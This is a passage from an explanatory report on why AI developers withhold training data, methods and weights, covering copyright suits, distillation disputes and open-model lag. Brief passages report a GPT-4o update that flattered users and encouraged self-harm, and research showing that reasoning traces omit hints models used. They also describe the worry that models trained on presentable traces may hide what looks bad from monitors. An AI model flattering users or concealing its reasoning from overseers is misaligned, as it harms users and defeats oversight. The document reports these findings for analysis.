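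What Meta continued to disclose also suggests that copyright was a concern. Islam and Zaman scored the Llama papers separately on how well they disclosed data acquisition and data processing. The acquisition score fell from 2 to 1 to 0 over Llama 1, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, while the processing score went from 3 to 0 and back to 3. With Llama 3.1, then, Meta described its filtering but withheld its sources. If it had mainly wanted to protect its methods from competitors, it would probably have done the reverse, since many of the sources are widely used. Other open-weight developers do something similar. In Islam and Zaman's sample of 27 open-weight entries, developers adequately explained the purpose of their data processing for 14 and the methods for ten, but named their largest public datasets for only one. This argument doesn't apply to a developer such as OpenAI, which discloses almost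 nothing about its sources or its processing.

### What discovery has brought out

Meta's sources eventually became public despite its silence. According to the plaintiffs' figures, reported by Infobae, it downloaded about 116.3 terabytes from pirate libraries between 2022 and 2024, with 80.6 from LibGen and 35.7 from Anna's Archive. Much of the dispute is now about BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people usually upload pieces of a file to others while downloading it. According to an internal Meta log, staff once chose direct file transfers over torrents because sharing the content outward would not be legally acceptable.

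Meta argues that uploading was inherent to BitTorrent and that Anna's Archive offered its collections in bulk only by torrent, according to TorrentFreak's *Uploading Pirated Books via BitTorrent Qualifies as Fair Use, Meta Argues*. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that the plaintiffs have evidence that a Meta engineer wrote a script to limit the sharing.

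The information has come out slowly. In early 2025 Meta admitted that it had held back relevant documents until after the discovery deadline. In September 2026 a magistrate judge, Thomas Hixson, ordered it to hand over the record of every command typed on the servers it used for torrenting. The authors suing Meta hope to learn from these records which works it took. On 19 October Hixson ordered Meta to name everyone who had approved the downloads and to explain how it had acquired nine terabytes of pirate-library data that it deleted in July 2023 (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen*, 2026). He also decided to read parts of Meta's internal catalogue of training data in private before ruling whether the plaintiffs may see them.

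Even an account given in court can look incomplete. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that Meta told one group of plaintiffs it had trained on nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, and that a federal judge replied that this "seems rather fanciful to me". More than three years after the first complaint, secrecy has given Meta time and made its opponents' work more expensive, but it has not prevented the lawsuits.

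### What the courts have decided about training

Meta's main defence is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges look at the purpose of the use, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. In AI cases, the parties mostly argue about whether training is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose, and whether it harms that market.

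Two California judges ruled within three days of each other in June 2025 on whether training a language model on books is fair use. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that it was, and that scanning books Anthropic had bought was too. But he rejected the defence for the millions of books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries and kept in a general collection. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) notes that Alsup left open whether downloading pirated copies purely for training would have been fair use, because Anthropic had also kept them for other uses.

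In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training of Llama. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found the use highly transformative, so the 13 authors suing Meta needed to win decisively on market harm, but they had no meaningful evidence of it. He limited the ruling to those 13 authors. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), an automated summary, adds that he expected such copying to be illegal in many cases and thought companies would generally need to pay.

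Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book before fees, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that the settlement covers only works on an agreed list and only conduct before 25 August 2025, and that owners can still sue over what Claude writes. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. It stated that it had not included those datasets in the training data of any commercially released language model.

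If that statement is right, an accurate list of Claude's training sources would not have included the books that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. Anthropic paid because of how it got and kept the files. So a developer that bought or licensed its books has much less to fear from publishing a list than one that took them from a pirate library. It could still be sued successfully, since Chhabria decided for Meta on the evidence before him, and other authors may bring better evidence of lost sales.

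An appeal court has since ruled against a developer over training itself. According to The Rio Times, the Third Circuit held on 29 September 2026 that it was not fair use for ROSS Intelligence, a legal-research start-up, to copy 2,243 summaries of legal points from Thomson Reuters to train a search tool. The court's reasons included harm to a developing market for licensing such material. The court also distinguished the search tool from generative models because the tool could not write new text, so the ruling doesn't settle whether training chatbots is fair use.

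### The cases against OpenAI, Google and Meta in November 2026

The largest pending decision is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, including those of the New York Times and the Authors Guild. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide on fair use without a trial. As of 11 November, he had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and had yet to rule (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Although OpenAI did not publish a list of sources for GPT-4, the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

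Legal discovery has hurt OpenAI in ways that publishing a list of its training sources would not have. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* quotes an unsealed message in which the head of ChatGPT called the company's products "largely substitutive" for those of publishers, which bears directly on market harm. Lawyers disagree about how much the message will matter.

Google has faced a class action by authors and artists in California since 2023. The two sides have argued over whether the court should certify the class, and both oppose a late attempt by seven textbook authors to lead their own group, which the court is due to hear on 6 January 2027 (PayAuthors, 2026, *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'*). In a separate suit from July 2026, publishers allege that Google trained Gemini on works they supplied to Google Books,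 Play Books and Scholar (Southern, 2026, *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*).

Kadrey v. Meta continues over the torrenting, and in March 2026 the court let the authors add a claim that Meta had helped other people infringe by uploading books to them. The authors have also asked for permission to appeal against the fair-use ruling, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Weld (2026) reports in *Judge Removes Boies Schiller As Class Counsel In AI Case* that the judge removed one of the authors' law firms as interim class counsel on 3 November, after earlier criticising how long it took to add the new claim. Hundreds more authors have sued over Llama and the newer Muse models, according to Weld (2026) in *Authors Bring Copyright Suits Targeting Meta's AI Training*.

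### Competitive value

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the commercial reason in an interview with The Verge in March 2023. He said that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters.

Islam and Zaman cite experiments in which the age, mix and filtering of training data changed how well a model performed, and some of these effects persisted after fine-tuning. Developers find good mixes by training many smaller models and comparing them, which is expensive. A rival that could download the finished dataset or copy the exact proportions would save much of that money.

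A list of sources is worth much less to a rival. Every developer knows about Common Crawl, and as Islam and Zaman point out, naming it doesn't reveal which pages a developer selected or how the developer changed them. A list is commercially sensitive mainly when it contains something unusual, such as a private archive that a competitor might try to license too.

In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said foreign developers have an advantage in open models because American ones "have to comply with many additional restrictions on training data" (The Straits Times, *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026). He was asking for looser rules, not defending secrecy. But if American companies compete partly on how much legal risk they will take with data, a company that publishes its sources takes more of that risk.

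### Contracts with data sellers

AI companies increasingly pay for data. David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers that negotiates licences, told Digiday that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral had all signed deals with publishers. A company that licenses an archive can hardly publish it, since the publisher could then no longer sell access to it.

Contracts can also require the parties to keep a deal secret. The October order in the Meta cases made public that Meta had licensed Fox Corporation content for AI training. Judge Hixson kept the price secret as commercially sensitive. According to PayAuthors, Meta had mistakenly given the plaintiffs unredacted copies of the licence, and the judge told them to destroy the copies.

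A developer can name the source of licensed data without disclosing the price. OpenAI has announced many of its deals with publishers, and IBM names the sources of its licensed data. Contracts also don't cover pages that a developer collected from the open web, which make up the bulk of most language models' pretraining data. So contracts explain only part of what developers withhold.

Developers may also have a less respectable motive for keeping licences quiet, which is that revealing what they pay some publishers could help others who are suing them. Buttle argues that the deals establish a market price for news content, which weakens the claim that taking it without payment is fair. The Third Circuit accepted an argument of this sort against ROSS, though Chhabria rejected the plaintiffs' claim for lost licence fees in Kadrey.

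### Personal data and illegal material

Web pages contain names, addresses, medical stories and other information that people did not expect to end up in a dataset. Meta wrote in the Llama 2 paper that it had tried to remove sites with a lot of personal information about private individuals. Such filters miss some of this information, and publishing the dataset would expose it. Developers cannot publish users' conversations with a chatbot.

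Withholding training data only partly protects the people whose personal information it contains, because a model can reproduce some of the text it was trained on. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered training text from GPT-2, including names and contact details, by querying the model. Carefully filtering the data before training protects people better than keeping it secret.

Privacy is not a good reason to withhold a list either. Users who want to know whether a company trains on their messages need only a yes or no, which exposes nobody. Meta gave this answer for Llama 2, writing that the data included nothing from its own products and services. In Islam and Zaman's audit, Llama 3.1 lost the point awarded for this disclosure.

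When a dataset is public, outsiders can find illegal material in it, as happened with LAION-5B. The German non-profit LAION published this dataset of links to billions of captioned images, and developers used it to train several image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it had found links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in the dataset. LAION withdrew it and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

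A cautious lawyer would conclude from this that publishing data is dangerous. The Open Source Initiative described this incentive problem, in which the developer that discloses its data gets the blame. But researchers could find the images only because LAION had published the links, and nobody can run the same check on a closed company's data without its consent. A developer could let a trusted body inspect the data privately, without spreading the material. Text that is legal but dangerous, such as detailed laboratory protocols for working with viruses, needs similar care, and some developers now filter it out before training so that their weights are safer to release.

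### Fully open models as a test

Several organisations have published the data behind useful models, so these reasons do not always prevent publication. These organisations have dealt with the rights of authors and website owners in different ways.

The Allen Institute for AI published the data for Olmo 3, much of it from the open web, along with the code that processed it. It released the collection under an open licence, but this can't settle the rights in each text. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre were stricter with Apertus, which they released in September 2025 in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Websites can use a robots.txt file to ask automated collectors to stay away. The Apertus team applied these requests retroactively, so if a site had blocked AI collectors by early 2025, the team also removed its pages from older collections.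 EleutherAI and its partners were stricter still in 2025 with the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is either out of copyright or under an open licence.

These models perform respectably, according to their developers' own figures. The Allen Institute reported that its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size, after training on about a sixth as much text. The Apertus team reported that its models rival open-weight models on multilingual tests. EleutherAI's partners trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the Common Pile and found them comparable to Llama 1 and Llama 2 at that size, which put them about two years behind.

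This evidence does not show how much publishing training data would harm a company at the frontier. In August 2026, Reuters described three open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash, as rivalling the top American systems, and none of them comes with its training data. Fully open projects trail these models, but they also have far less computing power, so their data policy may explain little of the gap. They may also face less legal risk, because a plaintiff has less to gain from suing a university or a non-profit than from suing Meta. The fully open models do show that a developer can publish its data, or respect opt-outs, and still produce a model that people would want to use.

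Open-source developers depend on the outcome of the New York copyright case more than their richer competitors do. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Why Wikimedia Is Speaking Up in a Major AI Copyright Case* (2026) argues that if training is not fair use, only the largest companies will be able to pay for content, and many open-source developers will drop out. The foundation, which takes neither side, also warns that a blanket right to use content would lead publishers to restrict access to more of their work.

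Researchers have learned things from published data that they couldn't have learned from weights. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute released in 2025, shows users within seconds which passages of a model's answer appear word for word in the training data. A match doesn't prove that the model took the phrase from that document, but it lets the user check whether a suspicious claim has a source. Islam and Zaman note that audits of C4, one of the sources for Llama 1, found test questions in the data and showed that the filters had removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities. Other audits found text labelled as the wrong language.

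None of the 14 reproducible entries in Islam and Zaman's sample had an adequate breakdown of the data by language, and only three had one by subject. When the data is public, outsiders can at least do this counting themselves. They can't check test results this way for the companies in the transparency index, and Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to lead companies to disclose much more about training data.

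### Inferring undisclosed data from a model's outputs

Outsiders can learn something about secret training data by studying the model. The best evidence is a model's ability to continue a book for pages in the author's exact words, which means the text was almost certainly in its training data, probably many times over. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues used this test in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) and found that the largest Llama 3.1 model they examined had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. So outsiders learned that these books were in the data even though Meta had published only percentages. But recall doesn't show whether Meta got the text from a pirate library or from a copy on an ordinary web page.

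A model's failure to recite a book is no evidence that the developer left the book out of the training data. Cooper and colleagues found that even large models had not memorised most of the books tested, either in whole or in part. A developer can also make recall rarer by removing duplicate text before training, or block it by filtering the finished product's output. In 2023 researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, got ChatGPT to produce thousands of passages of training text that it did not produce in normal use.

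For texts that a model can't recite, researchers have tried statistical tests of whether it predicts a passage unusually well, which would suggest that it was trained on it. These tests are much less reliable than recitation. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Michael Duan and colleagues checked several of them on models that EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, so the right answers were known. In most settings the tests did barely better than guessing. They also found that some earlier studies had overstated how well the tests worked, because the texts known to be in the training data were older than the comparison texts, and a test can detect that difference in age instead of whether a text was used in training.

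Such tests may work better on a whole collection than on a single document, since many weak signals can add up. But a novelist with one book that few people have quoted online will usually learn nothing definite from the model. Asking a chatbot whether it was trained on the book doesn't help, because it can easily make up the answer.

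## Why do developers keep their methods secret, and does secrecy work?

Most leading developers also keep secret how they turn data into a model. OpenAI set the pattern in March 2023, when it published a technical report on GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, its architecture or the computing power used to train it. As a result, outsiders know much less about newer closed models. Yet developers with perhaps a tenth of the computing power have followed a few months behind, so it isn't obvious what the secrecy achieves.

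### What outsiders could do with the details

After pretraining, developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The recipe consists of the tasks, the scoring rules and a large number of settings. Developers usually withhold it, along with the details in the other rows of this table:

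| Withheld detail | Use to a rival | Use to a safety researcher | Use to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and architecture | Copy a design that works | Judge whether findings from open models carry over | Estimate who could afford to run a stolen copy |
| Computing power | Work out what it costs to compete | Separate the effect of scale from that of better methods | Check whether the model passes a legal threshold |
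| Data mix | Copy the proportions | Trace a bias or a dangerous skill to its source | Check claims about copyright and privacy |
| Reinforcement-learning recipe | Train the same skills for less money | See which behaviour the developer rewarded | Compare the rewards with the developer's public claims |
| Raw reasoning traces | Train its own model on them | Look for signs of deception | Investigate how a model reached a harmful decision |

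The computing figure is useful to a regulator and gives a rival little. Whether to publish the recipe and the traces is harder to decide, because they are valuable to both rivals and safety researchers. A developer could still show them in confidence to a regulator or a vetted researcher, so commercial value alone doesn't justify hiding them from everyone.

### The reasons developers give

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of its methods. Sutskever told The Verge at the time that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition.

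The competitive reason is easy to believe. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments. A rival that knew which experiments had worked could avoid repeating the failed ones. The safety reason is weak for most items in the table, since knowing a detail like the parameter count doesn't help anyone build a weapon. The safety reason is stronger for the reinforcement-learning recipe, because publishing it could help careless developers make capable models sooner.

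Protection against copying became a more prominent reason for secrecy with reasoning models. When OpenAI released the first of these, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning and withheld the raw trace, citing competitive advantage, the user's experience and its wish to monitor the traces. The monitoring argument is that a model trained to write traces fit for customers may learn to leave out whatever looks bad, and the developer would then lose a way of catching it. So the developer leaves the traces raw and doesn't show them. This is a decent reason to keep raw traces out of a consumer product, but not to withhold them from independent researchers.

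### Distillation, step by step

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original technique the student learns from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Outsiders can't normally get all those probabilities from a closed model, so they use its text. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate that distillation in this sense just means prompting a model for outputs that can serve as another model's training data. The usual steps are:

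1. The developer collects questions in an area it wants to improve, or asks the teacher to write some.
2. It sends them to the teacher, often with an instruction to show all the working.
3. It discards bad answers by running the code, checking known solutions or asking a model to grade them.
4. It fine-tunes the student to predict the remaining answers token by token.

The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English. A developer can also use the teacher model to grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning, so that the student is not trained on the teacher's answers.

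A visible reasoning trace makes distillation much more effective. If the teacher answers a competition problem with "204", the student learns only the answer to that problem. A trace of several thousand tokens also shows how the teacher split up the problem, which approach it abandoned and how it checked the result, and the student learns from each of those steps. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 questions with traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 27% to 50%, a gain that 1,000 answers without traces would be very unlikely to produce.

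DeepSeek tried the same thing on a larger scale with its reasoning model R1, whose traces it doesn't hide. It trained smaller models on 800,000 examples (about four billion tokens by Epoch AI's count). The results below include two other common tests, MATH (mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Parameters active per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
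| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples, and it reached only 47% on AIME, far below the model of the same size trained on R1's examples.

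The smallest student model did badly, though, and these tests are narrow. Epoch AI guesses, from what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. The developer would still have to build its own reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well in many settings.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

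In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models, but it didn't publish the evidence. DeepSeek responded in the peer-review file of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published that September. It denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but accepted that its web data might contain some of their output.

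A year later, Anthropic gave much more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and says the labs therefore went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary requests.

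Anthropic linked accounts through shared payment methods, internet addresses and other request data. In Moonshot's case, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax before it had released the model it was training, and saw it redirect nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of that version's release. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, so both companies apparently thought the traces were worth some effort to obtain.

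Outsiders can't check any of this, because the records are on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. It supports limits on chip exports to China, and it argued that Chinese progress doesn't show the limits have failed, because that progress depends partly on copying. Still, Toner noted that OpenAI and Google had reported similar campaigns.

The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, was less clear-cut. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, claimed to have information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model using an internal platform that switched between access routes to avoid detection. Researchers cited in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that there was no evidence for such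 claims. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV said Moonshot was already testing K3 in April or May, before Fable had been available long enough to have been distilled.

The timing is a weaker objection than it looks. Pretraining takes months, but a developer can add distilled examples near the end, and MiniMax had apparently needed a day to switch to a new teacher model. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, found K3 identifying itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is some evidence of distillation, but the web now contains so much text by Claude that a model could pick up the habit without distillation. Word patterns are ambiguous for the same reason. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of them that suggests DeepSeek switched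 from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, and rumours that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's.

In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wouldn't confirm the distillation claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

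Beijing has called such complaints groundless. In private talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported this. It also reported that Reuters had reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had become a mainstream industrial practice, which Beijing encourages. According to the article, distillation is not illegal. Anthropic complains that the labs broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, which is a matter of contract. The American companies are also in an awkward position to complain, since they trained on huge amounts of other people's text without permission and defend that in court.

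Zuckerberg wants looser rules on distillation as well as on training data. In an August 2026 essay, he argued that the United States must rethink its policy on both if it wants American open models to lead, according to Business Standard. He has a point, because a Californian company that ignores a competitor's terms of service is much easier to sue than one in Beijing. But Meta was behind OpenAI and Anthropic, so it stood to gain from permission to distill their models. Even Kratsios called distillation legitimate when developers use it to make smaller, more efficient models. He objected to covert copying on an industrial scale.

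### What users and researchers lose when traces are hidden

A lawyer who gets a wrong answer from a model with hidden reasoning can't see whether the model misread the contract, made up a clause or made an arithmetic error. A summary of the reasoning may help, but another model usually writes it and may leave out the mistake. OpenAI also charges customers for the hidden reasoning by billing it as output tokens.

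Safety researchers lose more from this secrecy. In September 2024 OpenAI sent warnings to people who tried to make o1 reveal its reasoning. Ars Technica reported that Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems, received one and complained that it hindered his safety testing. Anthropic now runs software to detect requests for step-by-step reasoning that could serve as training data. The software could easily flag a researcher who has honest reasons for sending thousands of similar questions.

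A visible trace is an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer. Anthropic's researchers tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) by adding hints to questions and checking whether a model that used a hint mentioned it in its trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Still, anyone could repeat that experiment on R1, while only the developer can run it on a model with hidden traces.

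Hiding the traces may not keep them from rivals either. The Stack's *Stolen valor* describes an August 2026 paper in which eight researchers showed that outsiders could recover hidden traces from several proprietary models. The researchers suggested that Moonshot may have done so and also implicated Z.ai, another Chinese developer. If they did, the secrecy kept the traces from honest users but not from the competitors it was meant to stop.

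### How much leaks out in other ways

Outsiders can calculate the computing power behind an open-weight model quite accurately. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is also the figure in the database of Epoch AI, which labels its estimates by confidence and scores models on an index of many benchmarks:

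| Model | Released | Weights | Estimated operations | Confidence | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 133.1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

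Secrecy about computing power seems to work, since the database has no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026. Outsiders can estimate other numbers indirectly. A model has to read its active weights from memory for every token it writes, so its speed and price give a clue to its size. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used this to estimate that GPT-4o has roughly 200 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A rival can learn from such figures how much it would have to spend, but not how to use the money.

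Staff who leave take their knowledge of a developer's methods with them. California, where OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most non-compete agreements, so researchers can join a competitor immediately. Trade-secret law forbids them from taking documents, but they still remember which experiments failed. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, though Epoch AI points out that staff also move towards the richest companies. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

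Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for others to build their own version. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a rival to DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2, within seven months, when DeepMind had given only an outline of its system. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. *Keeping up with the GPTs* also reports a second-hand claim that Anthropic reproduced the idea behind o1 within about two weeks of the announcement.

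Open-weight developers publish methods that closed developers would keep secret. DeepSeek's papers, the best-known case, describe multi-head latent attention, which compresses the stored intermediate results that take up a lot of memory in a long conversation, and a reinforcement-learning method called group relative policy optimisation. In this method, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training pushes the model towards answers with positive scores and away from those with negative scores, and pushes harder when the score is further from zero. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. This method saves a lot of memory because earlier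 ones typically needed a second large model to estimate how good an average answer would be.

DeepSeek used it to train R1 and published an account of the training in January 2025, four months after OpenAI had announced o1 without explaining how it worked. DeepSeek withheld the training data, but its account gave other developers a usable method for training reasoning models. Closed developers can read these papers too, so they can use their competitors' ideas while sharing few of their own. This makes secrecy worthwhile for an individual company even if it hardly slows the field.

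### How far behind are open models?

Open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. To allow for noise, it recalculated its index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. This test is generous to open models, and the lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score.

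*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks that a model has to break into over many steps. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the networks. AISI trusts the second figure less because it had fewer networks than short tasks to test on. For most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

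Later figures are at the upper end of AISI's 2026 range of four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months on hacking in October 2026, and about seven months in September on a test of how well models follow furniture-assembly photos.

| Measured by | Skills | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
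| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual and spatial reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The general figure for the gap is probably too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers may also have better models that they haven't released. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found K3 far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, with distillation as a possible explanation. A model trained on another model's answers to common problems may have little to fall back on when a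 problem is new.

### A short lag has two readings

Secrecy may do very little to delay rivals. Epoch AI estimates that a company that learned all of a rival's methods on release day might still need three months to train a new model. If so, secrecy would explain only about one month of a four-month lag, or four months of a seven-month lag. This calculation is crude, since open developers don't wait for each release before they start. But comparisons of computing power also suggest that secrecy has little effect. Kimi K2.5 scored almost as high as GPT-5 less than six months later, with roughly a tenth of the estimated computing power. Either its developer, Moonshot, had methods at least as good as OpenAI's by then, or it got a lot of help from other companies' models.

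Secrecy also explains only part of the lag, because closed developers would be ahead even if they published everything. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. But those two Chinese companies spent more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently couldn't learn everything they needed from others.

On the other reading, a lead of a few months is worth a lot of money. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites two studies in which open models cost 70% to 90% less than closed ones of equal ability. A closed developer can charge these higher prices mainly while it offers something nobody else does. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annual revenue at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion every four months, and judged that recent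 open models can do many of the tasks that earned that revenue. Only part of the revenue depends on being ahead, but even a tenth of four months' revenue, about $2.2 billion, would pay for extensive efforts to keep methods secret.

The months-long lag matters for security too. AISI describes it as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A developer might also extend a short lead by using its own models to speed up research.

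Researchers could test the two readings by comparing how long rivals take to match an advance whose method is public with how long they take to match a secret one, at similar levels of computing power. Meta is a partial test because it has money and staff from competing companies. Its Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, about level with Claude Opus 4.6 from two months earlier. This suggests that a rich company can quickly match its rivals despite their secrecy, but it is only one case.

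The crackdown on distillation is another test. If Anthropic and OpenAI have shut out most of the fraudulent accounts, and copying was as important as they claim, Moonshot and MiniMax should fall further behind over the next few releases. The longer lags measured in autumn 2026 fit that prediction, but they come from different tests, so they can't confirm it. If customers leave a closed developer within weeks of an open model catching up, its revenue depends on its lead of a few months. If they stay, they are paying for something else, such as reliability or support, and the developer could probably publish more of its methods without losing them.

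## Why do developers keep weights closed?

Publishing a model's weights gives the finished model to rivals and everyone else, while publishing its methods helps rivals build a similar one. Developers that keep their weights closed often cite safety, but Björkegren recounts that some observers noticed the industry became secretive at about the time its models became commercially valuable. A company can have both safety and commercial motives, and outsiders can hardly tell them apart because both lead it to keep its weights closed.

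### Nobody can recall a release

Keeping weights closed lets a developer withdraw a faulty version of a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it released that August, because others have downloaded copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two cases and reports over 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month.

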